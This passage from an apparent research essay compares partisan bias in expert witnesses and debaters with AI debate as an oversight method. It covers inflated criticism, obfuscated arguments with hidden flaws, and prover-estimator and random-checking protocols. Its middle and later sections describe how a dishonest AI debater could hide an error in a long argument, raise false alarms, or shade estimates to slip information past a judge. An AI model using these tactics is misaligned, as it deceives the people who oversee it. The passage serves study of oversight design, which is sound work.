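Arbiyah and colleagues suspect that the students, who took part online, paid too little attention to who had hired them. Nearly half of those who started dropped out, and the researchers excluded many who could not say which side had appointed them. The students may also not have expected an expert to help one side, because they lived in Belgium and the Netherlands, where courts use inquisitorial procedure.

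The letters also make the positive results hard to interpret. In Arbiyah and colleagues' version, the defence lawyer pointed out that the mother had questioned the girl suggestively, and the prosecutor stressed that the girl's statement was detailed and spontaneous. Such points might persuade someone with no loyalty to either side. Sauerland and colleagues, whose letters also stressed favourable evidence, may therefore have measured the effect of a one-sided briefing as well as that of working for a side. An experiment on AI critics would have the same problem if only the attacking critic's instructions listed likely weaknesses.

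In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave an ambiguous abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how experts assess witnesses' credibility. Participants were told that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. They rated the credibility of the allegations from 0 to 100, then selected the evidence they found most compelling. The researchers scored each selection from −1 (all the evidence favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the alleged victim).

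All the groups were sceptical, with average credibility ratings between 19 and 32. The ratings did not differ significantly by side, but the selections of evidence did. Defence participants' selections scored 0.19 lower than those of participants working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that the choice of evidence may reveal a bias that explicit ratings do not.

But the two results in Otzipka and Volbert's study are nearly the same size. The side accounted for about 3.6% of the variation in ratings (*p* = 0.060) and 3.9% of the variation in evidence scores (*p* = 0.047), with the *p*-values just either side of the conventional 0.05 cut-off. The study is therefore weak evidence for a shift in both. McAuliff and Arter's experiment is better support for the claim that the side changes which evidence people stress but not their conclusions.

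### Instructions that did not remove the effect

Sauerland and colleagues tried two simple remedies, and neither removed the difference between the sides. In one experiment, they asked some students to look for elements that supported the girl's statement and elements that counted against it. In another, they gave students three possible explanations of the case to consider.

The students had read the case file before they considered these explanations, so they might already have made up their minds. Arbiyah and colleagues therefore presented two possible explanations before the students read the file. This did not help either, but the letters had produced no bias to remove, so the experiment was a poor test. Short's participants worked from defence materials, and reminding them of an expert witness's duties also failed to help, but with only 38 participants the study could have detected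 only a large improvement.

Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants use a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer designed for intelligence analysts. These participants considered three explanations: that the abuse had happened, that the child was lying, or that somebody had influenced her account. They listed the relevant evidence in a table and marked each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or neutral towards each explanation. They then deleted any item with the same mark for all three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it.

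The method made no significant difference to the ratings or to the choice of evidence. Of the 31 defence participants who used it, 26 selected only evidence that favoured the defence. A likely reason is that the person using the table still decides which evidence belongs in it and what each item means.

Some interventions have worked. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff reduced bias among people playing opposing litigants by having them list the weaknesses in their own case. That task is narrower than considering both sides, and harder to do while thinking only about one's strengths. Arbiyah and colleagues describe a murder-case experiment by Rassin. Telling people about an alternative suspect had no effect, but making them check the police's findings against that alternative did. However, Rassin's participants had no side, and Otzipka and Volbert found no benefit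 from their table, which required similar checking. The evidence is too mixed to support a general rule, but it gives little reason to expect that telling an AI critic to be balanced will undo the effect of assigning it a side.

### Whether partisans believe what they overstate

Partisans can overstate strategically, claiming more than they believe because it helps their side. For example, a critic might allege that the merge program crashes on an empty list while thinking this unlikely. Partisans can also overstate sincerely, believing a claim they would not have believed if they weren't on that side. A critic might search so hard for a bug that it comes to rate the same crash as probable.

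The experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment appear to have thought they were objective. After the researchers sent them their scores for comparison, they still believed that allegiance affected other people. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Murrie and Boccaccini call this a blind spot. But anyone who had knowingly adjusted their scores hoping for more work would also have denied it, so the denials are weak evidence that the experts were sincere.

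Paying people for the accuracy of their private beliefs is a better test, because partisans who are only arguing strategically should still answer honestly when accuracy can earn them money. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this test at four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. The 473 participants had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. For a motion about free movement in the European Union, one statement concerned the share of British people in a survey who thought that the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

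The two sides held the same beliefs on average before they knew the motions. After preparing, they differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the statements that helped its case. Debaters also thought their side of the motion was more likely to win in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result, with a gap of about 6 points. However, a debater's side had no clear effect before the debate on how they divided money between charities.

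This bias persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side. The gap in factual beliefs was then about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8, even though debaters counted more arguments for their opponents than they had before the debate. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues also varied the prize between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no detectable effect on the gap in factual beliefs, and its apparent effect on confidence was not statistically significant. More experienced and more successful debaters were less biased about facts, but not about their side's chances.

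An older experiment suggests that having a role changes how people read evidence. Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same documents about a road accident and had them bargain as the opposing parties in a lawsuit. Some learned which party they would play before reading the documents, and others only afterwards. Those who knew their roles first disagreed more about what a judge would award, by 0.93 standard deviations according to Schwardmann and colleagues' review, even though they earned money for accurate predictions. Everyone had a role by the time they made their predictions, so posturing alone should not have produced this difference. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found effects about half as large.

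These studies are good evidence that some overstatement is sincere, but they don't suggest that most of it is. Debaters argue without reservation for the motion they are assigned to defend, yet their private beliefs moved by only a few percentage points. The participants were also students and competitive debaters. Expert witnesses may have stronger reasons to protect their objectivity or to believe that they are objective.

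Schwardmann and colleagues found that adjudicators gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. If language models also argue better for positions they believe, training a critic to win could shift its private assessments along with its arguments. An experiment on human debaters cannot establish that, but researchers could check by questioning a critic separately before and after training, with a reward for accurate answers.

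### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Penalties for false allegations work best against strategic overstatement. Suppose a critic gains 1 point when a check confirms its allegation and loses *c* points when a check disproves it. If the critic believes that the allegation is true with probability *p*, it expects to gain by making the allegation when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With no penalty, *c* is 0, and the critic gains by alleging anything that has some chance of being true. With a penalty of 3 points, the critic needs to be more than 75% sure. A critic that assigns a 60% chance to the crash on an empty list would therefore allege it if there were no penalty, but not if the penalty were 3 points.

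Suppose that arguing for rejection has raised the critic's own estimate from 60% to 80%. The 3-point penalty no longer deters it, because it now expects to gain points on average. A 9-point penalty would deter it, because the critic would have to be more than 90% sure. But that penalty would also silence a well-calibrated critic with an 85% chance of being right, causing more misses. No penalty will deter a critic that is wrongly certain it is right. The debaters' response to a tenfold prize suggests that this is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

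If a critic believes its own overstated criticism, the remedy is to change what it knows when it forms its opinion. It could assess the answer before learning which side it will argue, as the less biased students in Babcock and colleagues' experiment did, or never learn its side at all. A critic that overstates strategically needs a different remedy, because it could assess the answer accurately and then argue for something else unless the judge can see the earlier assessment or penalise the departure from it.

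In practice a critic may do both, and a simple subtraction can show how much of each is present:

public claim − neutral estimate = (public claim − private belief) + (private belief − neutral estimate).

Strategic overstatement is the gap between what a critic tells the judge and what it privately believes. Sincere overstatement is the gap between that private belief and what the critic would have believed with no side. If a critic tells the judge that a crash is 95% likely, privately puts it at 70%, and would have put it at 55% with no side, then 25 points of the overstatement are strategic and 15 are sincere. The neutral estimate is hard to get from a person, who cannot forget having taken a side, but researchers can get it from a language model by giving the same answer to a fresh copy with neutral instructions. A model's private belief is harder to get, because a model trained to win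 debates may keep arguing even when the question is supposed to be private.

### The missing neutral expert

Murrie and colleagues compared prosecution experts only with defence experts. The three-point difference on the PCL-R could mean that prosecution experts scored three points too high, that defence experts scored three points too low, or some of each. Both could also have scored too high, one by more than the other. McAuliff and Arter also compared only the two sides. Their results show that the side changed what experts emphasised, but not how far each group departed from what it would have emphasised if it had worked for neither side. This is a serious limitation for inflated criticism, because the question concerns only one side, the attacker.

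A few researchers have included a neutral comparison. Schwardmann and colleagues asked adjudicators, who knew the motion but had no stake in the result, the same factual questions. The adjudicators' agreement with the proposition averaged 54.6, between the two teams' averages of 51.5 and 60.5. The researchers concluded that both sides had shifted by about the same amount. Adams and Jung (2020), whose work Short summarises, did their own rescoring of offenders from Canadian sentencing decisions. The prosecution's experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers did, but there were too few defence experts to draw a firm conclusion about them.

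An expert without an assigned side may still be closer to one side than the other. Chevalier and colleagues found that evaluators working for state agencies reported Static-99R results much as the prosecution's evaluators did. A researcher who used the state agency evaluators as the neutral baseline would attribute most of the disagreement to the defence.

Otzipka and Volbert's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of working for the attacking side, because it compared participants working for the defence, whose task was to cast doubt on the allegations, with participants working for the court. Averaged over both methods of assessment, the defence participants rated the credibility of the allegations at about 20 out of 100, compared with about 28 for the court's participants and about 27 for those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The differences between the groups were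 not statistically significant, although nearly all of the departure from the court's ratings was on the defence side, and much of that came from participants who used the competing-hypotheses table. On the choice of evidence, the difference between the defence participants and the court's was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.06), which is compatible with a substantial shift or none. The researchers had also deliberately written a case with no correct answer, so even a clear difference would not have shown which group was closer to the truth.

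## Whether opposing biases cancel out

A judge who averages two reports biased in opposite directions will get the right answer only if the biases are equally large. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, experts hired by the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher than experts hired by the defense. If each group had moved 1.5 points from its neutral score, the average would be right, but if only the prosecution's experts had moved, it would be 1.5 points too high.

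More generally, suppose that a flaw has a true severity of *s* on a 100-point scale. The critic reports *s* + *b*₁ and the proposer reports *s* − *b*₂. The average of the two reports is

*s* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2,

so the error is half the difference between the shifts, and it disappears only if they match. If the true severity is 50 and both sides shift by 20, the reports are 70 and 30 and the average is correct. If the critic shifts by 30 and the proposer by 10, the reports are 80 and 40 and the average is 60. A judge who knew the size of either shift could correct that report and ignore the other. Averaging helps only a judge who doesn't know the shifts but has good reason to think they are equal.

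### Why a verdict does not behave like an average

Shifts are especially unlikely to match when the answer is sound, because a better answer leaves the proposer less room to offset the critic's exaggeration with its own. Suppose a neutral reviewer would put the chance of a flaw in the merge program at 10%, and the judge rejects any program that seems more than 20% likely to have one. If the critic claims 50%, that is a shift of 40 points, but the proposer can shift only 10 points the other way, to zero. The two claims average 25%, so the judge rejects the program.

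Errors that cancel across many answers can still make individual verdicts wrong. Suppose one program has a 10% chance of a flaw and another has a 30% chance. If the critic argues better about the first and the proposer argues better about the second, the judge might estimate 25% and 15%. The average error is zero, but a judge who rejects programs above a 20% threshold gets both verdicts wrong.

Judges often do not average the two sides' claims. A program that crashes on an empty list is unacceptable however fast it is. If a critic falsely alleges such a crash, the proposer has to show that the allegation is false, because exaggerating the program's speed cannot make up for it.

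### Four premises

The stronger case for partisans therefore depends on what evidence reaches the judge. It has four premises:

1. Each side searches hard for evidence that helps it.
2. The sides have roughly equal skill and access to the evidence.
3. The judge can check claims, or can infer something when a side has nothing to show.
4. Each side can expose the other's false claims.

If all four premises hold, the judge sees the best evidence on both sides, and exaggerations do not last long. Economists have modelled each premise, usually by assuming some of the others.

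### Partisans and the incentive to search

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave the best-known argument that partisans search harder than a neutral adviser. Suppose a government must decide whether to raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to raise it, a good reason to cut it, both or neither. The government wants to change the budget only if it has evidence for one change and none for the other. Looking for either reason costs an adviser *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, which is the chance that the reason exists multiplied by the chance of finding it if it does. The government cannot verify how hard advisers search and can pay them only according to its final decision.

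Now let it hire two advocates, and pay the one who looks for reasons to raise the budget a wage *w* if the budget goes up. That happens only if this advocate finds something and the rival does not, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). Searching is worthwhile if

*w* ≥ *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)].

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model and gives this wage. At the lowest wage that works, the advocate's average pay exactly covers the cost of searching.

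A single adviser is harder to motivate. The government could pay this adviser *w* for any change to the budget. Looking for both reasons leads to a change with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*) and costs 2*K*, whereas looking for only one leads to a change with probability *x* and costs *K*. The adviser prefers to look for both only if

2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* ≥ *xw* − *K*,

which simplifies to *w* ≥ *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)]. If *K* is 1 and *x* is 0.3, the adviser must receive 8.33 for a change, and earns 3.50 on average for work that costs 2. The two advocates need only 4.76 each and cost the government 2 in total. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no wage will persuade the single adviser to look for both. The trouble is that a second discovery cancels the first and leaves the budget unchanged, so the adviser earns the same for finding two conflicting reasons as for finding nothing. An adviser who could stop after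 one discovery would always do so.

This is a good argument for giving searchers a side, but it has two limits when applied to critics. The version that Beniers and colleagues set out assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, so it explains why a critic with a side might find more real flaws but excludes inflated criticism from the start. The argument also assumes that searchers' pay depends on the decision. A developer who can confirm each alleged flaw, for example because somebody planted the bugs, can instead reward a neutral critic directly for what it finds.

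The timing of the search also matters. Beniers and colleagues let the search run for two periods. If one advocate finds evidence in the first, the rival can no longer win outright and can only restore the status quo. The government must then also pay advocates when the status quo prevails, so they sometimes earn money for doing nothing. Having the advocates search in turn reduces this waste, because the government can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found, but it makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. A critic that examines a finished answer is in the second advocate's position, so its reward could likewise depend on how strong the proposer's case already looks.

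Without the assumption that nobody conceals evidence, more searching can come with more concealment. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, study a party whose payoff rises in proportion to the judge's belief. Suppose that the belief starts at 50% and that any evidence will move it to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. A party that must disclose whatever it finds expects the belief to stay at 50% on average, so it expects to gain nothing from searching. It will search only if it can hide unfavourable results. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find a similar trade-off among advisers who share the decision maker's goals but hold different opinions. Advisers who disagree more with the decision maker search harder but reveal less of what they find. The decision maker still does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat.

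Adding an opponent does not necessarily remove the trade-off. When two parties have the same information, either can reveal what the other hides. But when they search independently, each has less influence on the judge and so less reason to search. Xu and Suen show that the judge can end up worse off with two parties than with one. Two copies of the same model reading the same program are closer to the case where both parties have the same information, although they may still examine different parts of the program.

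### Unequal sides and the burden of proof

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, shows that a judge can sometimes exploit inequality between partisan sides. Shin compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two opposing parties. Even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively.

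A simplified example shows how the burden of proof helps. Suppose that half of all answers are flawed, that the critic can prove the flaw in 80% of flawed answers, and that the proposer can prove only 30% of sound answers correct. Neither can prove anything false. If neither side proves its case, the answer is probably sound, because that happens with 70% of sound answers and only 20% of flawed ones. The judge should therefore accept an answer unless the critic proves a flaw. The judge will then be wrong only when the critic fails to prove a real flaw, which happens with 10% of all answers.

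An investigator who can settle 55% of cases (the average of 80% and 30%), whichever side is right, has to guess in the other 45% and gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 22.5%. The partisans do better here only because one can prove its case more often than the other. If each could prove its case 55% of the time, the judge's error rate would also be 22.5%. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) traces the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each further improvement in one party's information is worth more than the last. Xu and Suen think that part of Shin's result has a simpler cause, which is that two sources of information are better than one.

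But the judge has to know which side is better informed. A judge who wrongly placed the burden on the proposer would reject the 70% of sound answers that the proposer could not prove, and so would misjudge 35% of all answers, more than the investigator would. In laboratory comparisons, too, which procedure worked better has depended on what each party knew.

Differences in the two sides' costs lead to a similar rule. *The War of Information* (Pesendorfer, 2006) models two advocates who bear a cost to keep supplying a voter with information until one of them gives up. The advocate with higher costs is less likely to win, and the voter benefits if the other advocate's costs rise. In a court, the best burden of proof favours the side with higher costs. Applied to debate, this suggests placing a heavier burden of proof on the critic when alleging a flaw takes much less work than rebutting it.

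In real courts, the difference in resources between the parties can be large. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial rule may still be better, because under adversarial procedure each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation. AI developers can avoid this problem more easily than courts by using copies of one model with equal computing budgets. But equal debaters can have unequal tasks. Proving that a program never crashes is usually harder than showing one crash, and in some of the arguments described below, finding a flaw is much harder than hiding it.

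### Facts that somebody wants known

The most optimistic result about partisans comes from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), which models parties who can withhold facts but cannot invent them. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the truth comes out fully if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

A test of the merge program on an empty list meets this condition if both debaters have seen the result. The critic will show the judge the result if the program crashed, and the proposer will if it worked, so the judge does not need to be clever or know anything about programming. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can even remove the decision maker's need for background knowledge and strategic sophistication. In other settings, the decision maker also has to be sceptical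 about what the parties leave out.

This condition can easily fail. If both debaters rely on a test suite they know is unreliable, neither gains from mentioning this, so the judge won't find out. If only the critic has run the test and the result is favourable, the judge won't learn of it unless they infer it from the critic's silence. Many claims in a debate are also interpretations rather than verifiable facts. Either debater can say "This code is fragile" without any particular evidence.

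This suggests that when critics must always object, the judge can recover some of the information lost by treating an objection without checkable evidence as though the critic had said nothing. If a critic that usually finds real crashes can only complain that the program "may not handle unusual inputs", its failure to name such an input is mild evidence that the program is sound. This inference depends on the critic's ability to find and demonstrate existing flaws.

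### When exaggeration has a price

Suppose instead that the parties can misrepresent the facts, but at a cost, such as the risk of exposure. A small calculation shows when their exaggerations would match. Let the judge average the two severity reports, and let the critic gain one unit for every point by which the average rises. Exaggerating by *b*₁ points costs the critic *c*₁*b*₁²/2. Each extra point of exaggeration raises the average by half a point and costs the critic another *c*₁*b*₁, so the critic keeps exaggerating until these are equal:

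*c*₁*b*₁ = 1/2, which gives *b*₁ = 1/(2*c*₁).

By the same reasoning, the proposer chooses *b*₂ = 1/(2*c*₂). If *c*₁ is 1/60 and *c*₂ is 1/20, the critic shifts by 30 points and the proposer by 10, as in the earlier example where the average was 10 points too high. The shifts match only if both sides lose equally from the same amount of exaggeration. In Kenton and colleagues' game, a critic facing a sound answer has almost nothing to lose, so there is little reason to expect the shifts to match.

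One or both parties may also choose not to speak. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, each party can present evidence to an arbiter and can slant it, though slanting it takes effort. In equilibrium the two never testify together, so the arbiter never has two opposite exaggerations to average. A party testifies alone if the evidence strongly favours it, and neither testifies if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. An arbiter who could summon both parties would hear one over-report and the other under-report, and might recover the truth from the two reports, but both parties would have wasted effort on slanting their evidence. Emons and Fluet conclude that either procedure can be better, depending on the conditions.

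Unlike these parties, AI debaters have to speak, so the rules of debate need to penalize false statements. The usual hope is that the opponent's refutations will provide that penalty.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie has some intuitive support. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an honest opponent needs to find only one false statement. But that statement may be extremely hard to find, even for an opponent who is sure it exists.

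Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument that contained a fatal error but was so long that neither debater could locate it. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast mathematical tests establish that it is not prime, and they do so without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

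- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but cannot say which without effectively factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two and makes the same claim about each half. The judge finally checks one tiny range, which almost certainly contains no factor, so the false argument passes.

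Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where they saw no such obvious difference between honest and dishonest cases. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater starts with a claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, assumes it, and adds another of the same kind. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

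The same difficulty helps a dishonest critic. Suppose the proposer gives a correct argument with a hundred necessary steps, and the critic claims there is an error but says it cannot locate it. A judge who is 99% sure of each step, and treats the steps as independent, should think there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. The proposer cannot refute this false alarm because the critic has not identified a step to defend. In Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident of a single step for the honest debater to win. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

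To a judge, a long argument that is sound looks almost the same as one with a hidden flaw. In both cases, one debater considers the argument reliable, the other suspects a flaw, and nearly every step the judge might check is correct. The judge will let false answers through by trusting such arguments, but distrusting them would allow a critic to defeat true answers without identifying a specific error.

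### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one a person can judge.

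At the last step, Alice gains a reward equal to the size of Bob's error if she named the right direction and loses the same amount if she named the wrong one. In earlier rounds, she earns reward in a similar way for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose that Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of

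0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Obfuscation has earned her nothing, and Bob did not need to find the false subclaim.

The payoff also discourages exaggerated doubt. If Bob had given each subclaim only a 50% chance, Alice would again say "too low" and would gain 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average, and Bob would lose the same amount. A critic rewarded only for rejection would have no such reason to moderate its doubts. Alice can exploit Bob's exaggeration only if she knows which way he is wrong, which is not difficult when one subclaim in ten is false.

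Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can protect himself against any dishonest Alice, on average over the questions, without using vastly more computation than she does. The computation he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims, so each step must have few of them. The protection also assumes that the debaters have similar knowledge. In the discussion beneath *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary for a general audience, Irving acknowledged that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not defend against. He also acknowledged that the method needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows.

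An honest Alice has a different problem, because Bob can be completely wrong about her conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. Suppose her conclusion requires ten subclaims, all of which are true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and her conclusion no chance. These estimates are consistent with one another, and his estimate for each subclaim is only ten percentage points too low, so Alice has little error to point out in any of them.

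The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is never more than ρε, however the errors are arranged. For example, suppose a conclusion rests on a majority of 99 studies, and 66 support it. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. For errors to reverse it every time, even when they are spread evenly over the 66, each study must have at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. An argument with fifty necessary steps has a ρ of 50, because one error at a random step always overturns the conclusion, even though each step has only a 2% chance of being wrong.

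In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original definition of stability that had invalidated their main theorem. The corrected protocol still rejects unstable arguments, whether true or false. They describe this as erring on the side of safety, and argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends precisely on many uncertain judgements.

That is reasonable for a review of medical studies, but less so for a mathematical proof or a program in which every component has to work. Barnes said in the same discussion that the protocol should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes had always understood the problem as telling honest complex arguments from obfuscated ones, and a method can easily avoid false conclusions if it may ignore every argument that looks suspicious. This objection matters for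 inflated criticism because the critic can defeat a true answer without alleging any particular flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that Alice needs only one stable argument. In code review, she could supply many reliable tests instead of asking Bob to trust each line. They also prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. It is not known how often such evidence exists in practice, or whether human judges can tell when two pieces of evidence are independent.

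### Checking at random

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, and she also states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he selects a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a person checks the last subclaim, and Alice loses if she was wrong about it.

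Alice says 66 of the 99 studies support her, and Bob would check one of those 66 at random. If the majority is actually against her, she has misdescribed at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she had claimed only 50 supporting studies, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol treats an argument like this second one as too sensitive.

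In general, if every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the argument is *d* levels deep, one run exposes a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−*d*). If Alice's claim at one level is false, enough of her answers at the next level must be wrong to reverse her conclusion. Bob chooses among her answers with probabilities that give every such set of wrong answers at least a 1/ρ chance of containing his choice. Multiplying these chances over *d* levels gives the bound. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob catches a false answer at least once in 64 runs on average.

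The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question rather than on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which makes it harder to train. Bob also needs less skill in the new protocol, because he only has to understand the argument's structure, not which subclaims are false or how likely each one is to be true.

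It also gives a critic much less room to exaggerate. The rule for combining subclaims is fixed in advance, so Bob cannot present a badly named variable as a fatal flaw unless the rule already makes variable names matter. If Alice has a sufficiently stable argument and answers every subclaim correctly, she wins whatever Bob does.

But a small mistake by Alice can still overturn a sound answer. Suppose that 65 of the 99 studies support her and she wrongly counts one more. Her conclusion is still correct by a wide margin, and a single draw has only a 1 in 66 chance of finding the mistake. But the judge needs about 16 draws to catch genuine lies more than 99% of the time, and that many draws will find the harmless mistake in 22% of debates. If one failed check is enough to lose, Alice loses those debates despite being right. The judge could be more forgiving and look at the proportion of failed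 checks, which would be near 1.5% for the harmless mistake and at least 25% for a false conclusion, but this would require more draws to be equally reliable.

An answer that contains no mistakes can also fail. If its only argument has fifty necessary steps and the protocol allows a sensitivity of 4, Bob can defeat it by pointing this out. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this limitation if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking people questions without knowing how they reach their answers. To be right at least 90% of the time, such a protocol must ask at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* questions. For a three-level argument, that is about 51 questions if the sensitivity is 4 at every step, and 100,000 if it is 50.

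These guarantees also assume that the person who settles the final subclaim is always right. Opposing debaters cannot remove that person's errors about it, however the debate is arranged. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, a reader asked what would happen if people systematically considered negative-sounding claims improbable. Irving replied that this kind of systematic bias was a big issue and could make the method fail even if the debaters behaved as intended.

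### Slanted use of true evidence

A critic can mislead even with true claims, such as by describing only the one hospital in twelve where a treatment failed. An opponent can correct this omission if it knows about the other eleven hospitals and can reply, but the debate rules may prevent an effective reply. Barnes and Christiano found that when debaters could pursue only one of their opponent's claims, a dishonest debater could make several true claims with a misleading overall implication, leaving the honest debater no false claim to attack. They added a question to each round asking which answer the claims in that round supported, so that the honest debater could contest the implication directly.

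Holland and colleagues identify a kind of slant that the opponent has no reason to correct. They analyse an earlier protocol in which one debater estimates a probability at each step of a long calculation and the other can stop the debate to challenge an estimate. The judge upholds a challenge only if the estimate is wrong by more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance were two percentage points, a debater could shift every estimate by one point in the same direction without losing a challenge.

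Holland and colleagues measured how much such shading could reveal about a hidden matter the judge had not asked about. Small biases did not change the debate's outcome, but the information they carried accumulated with every round. Doubling the bias roughly quadrupled that information, up to a limit. This theoretical result concerns what a judge could learn from the transcript and does not show what real judges come to believe.

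As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also have the opponent check whether estimates over several rounds lean persistently in one direction. This makes it harder to hide a consistent slant in individually acceptable statements, but it gives the judge more work. The check suits numerical estimates better than prose, which has no agreed neutral point from which to measure a slant. Without such a check, a debater rewarded only for a favorable verdict gains nothing by correcting a slant that does not put that verdict at risk. A judge could therefore accept the merge program and still believe it is far more fragile than it is.

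## Adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding in experiments

Researchers can give people roles in an invented legal case to test whether opposing partisans search hard and expose each other's omissions. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began a long series of such experiments in the early 1970s. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) recounts their conclusion that adversarial procedure is better both at establishing the facts and at combating bias. Thibaut and Walker's results support the claim about bias better than the claim about facts.

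### A judge who already expects guilt

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind asked whether hearing from two opposing presenters makes a judge rely less on expectations formed before the trial. Diamond and Zeisel describe the design in a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*. The researchers gave half the participants an expectation of guilt by reading them a series of cases in which the conduct at issue had usually been unlawful. Every participant then heard fifty short facts about a new case, half suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and half suggesting the opposite. In the adversarial version, a defence presenter gave the favourable facts and a prosecution presenter gave the unfavourable ones. In the inquisitorial version, one person presented all fifty.

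Participants who had heard the earlier cases were generally more likely to find the defendant guilty, but this effect was smaller with two presenters. The legal scholar Lon Fuller had claimed this advantage for adversarial procedure. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what a known partisan tells them and are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. That can't be the whole explanation, because a judge who discounted both sides' evidence would have little left to rely on except the expectation formed from the earlier cases. Perhaps a separate defence presenter makes it harder to overlook the facts that contradict that expectation.

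The experiment tested how to present evidence but not how to find it, because both versions used the same fifty facts and no presenter could leave any out. The case also had no correct verdict, so the experiment could not show that two presenters made judges more accurate.

Whether a judge should ignore a prior expectation depends on the setting. Courts want judges to disregard how often other defendants were guilty, but a judge of AI answers often needs to know how common flaws are. In the earlier example of an unaligned critic, 20% of answers were flawed, and an objection raised the chance of a flaw to 46%. A judge who ignored the 20% and started from even odds would put the chance of a flaw at 77% after the same objection.

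### Who searched, and what reached the judge

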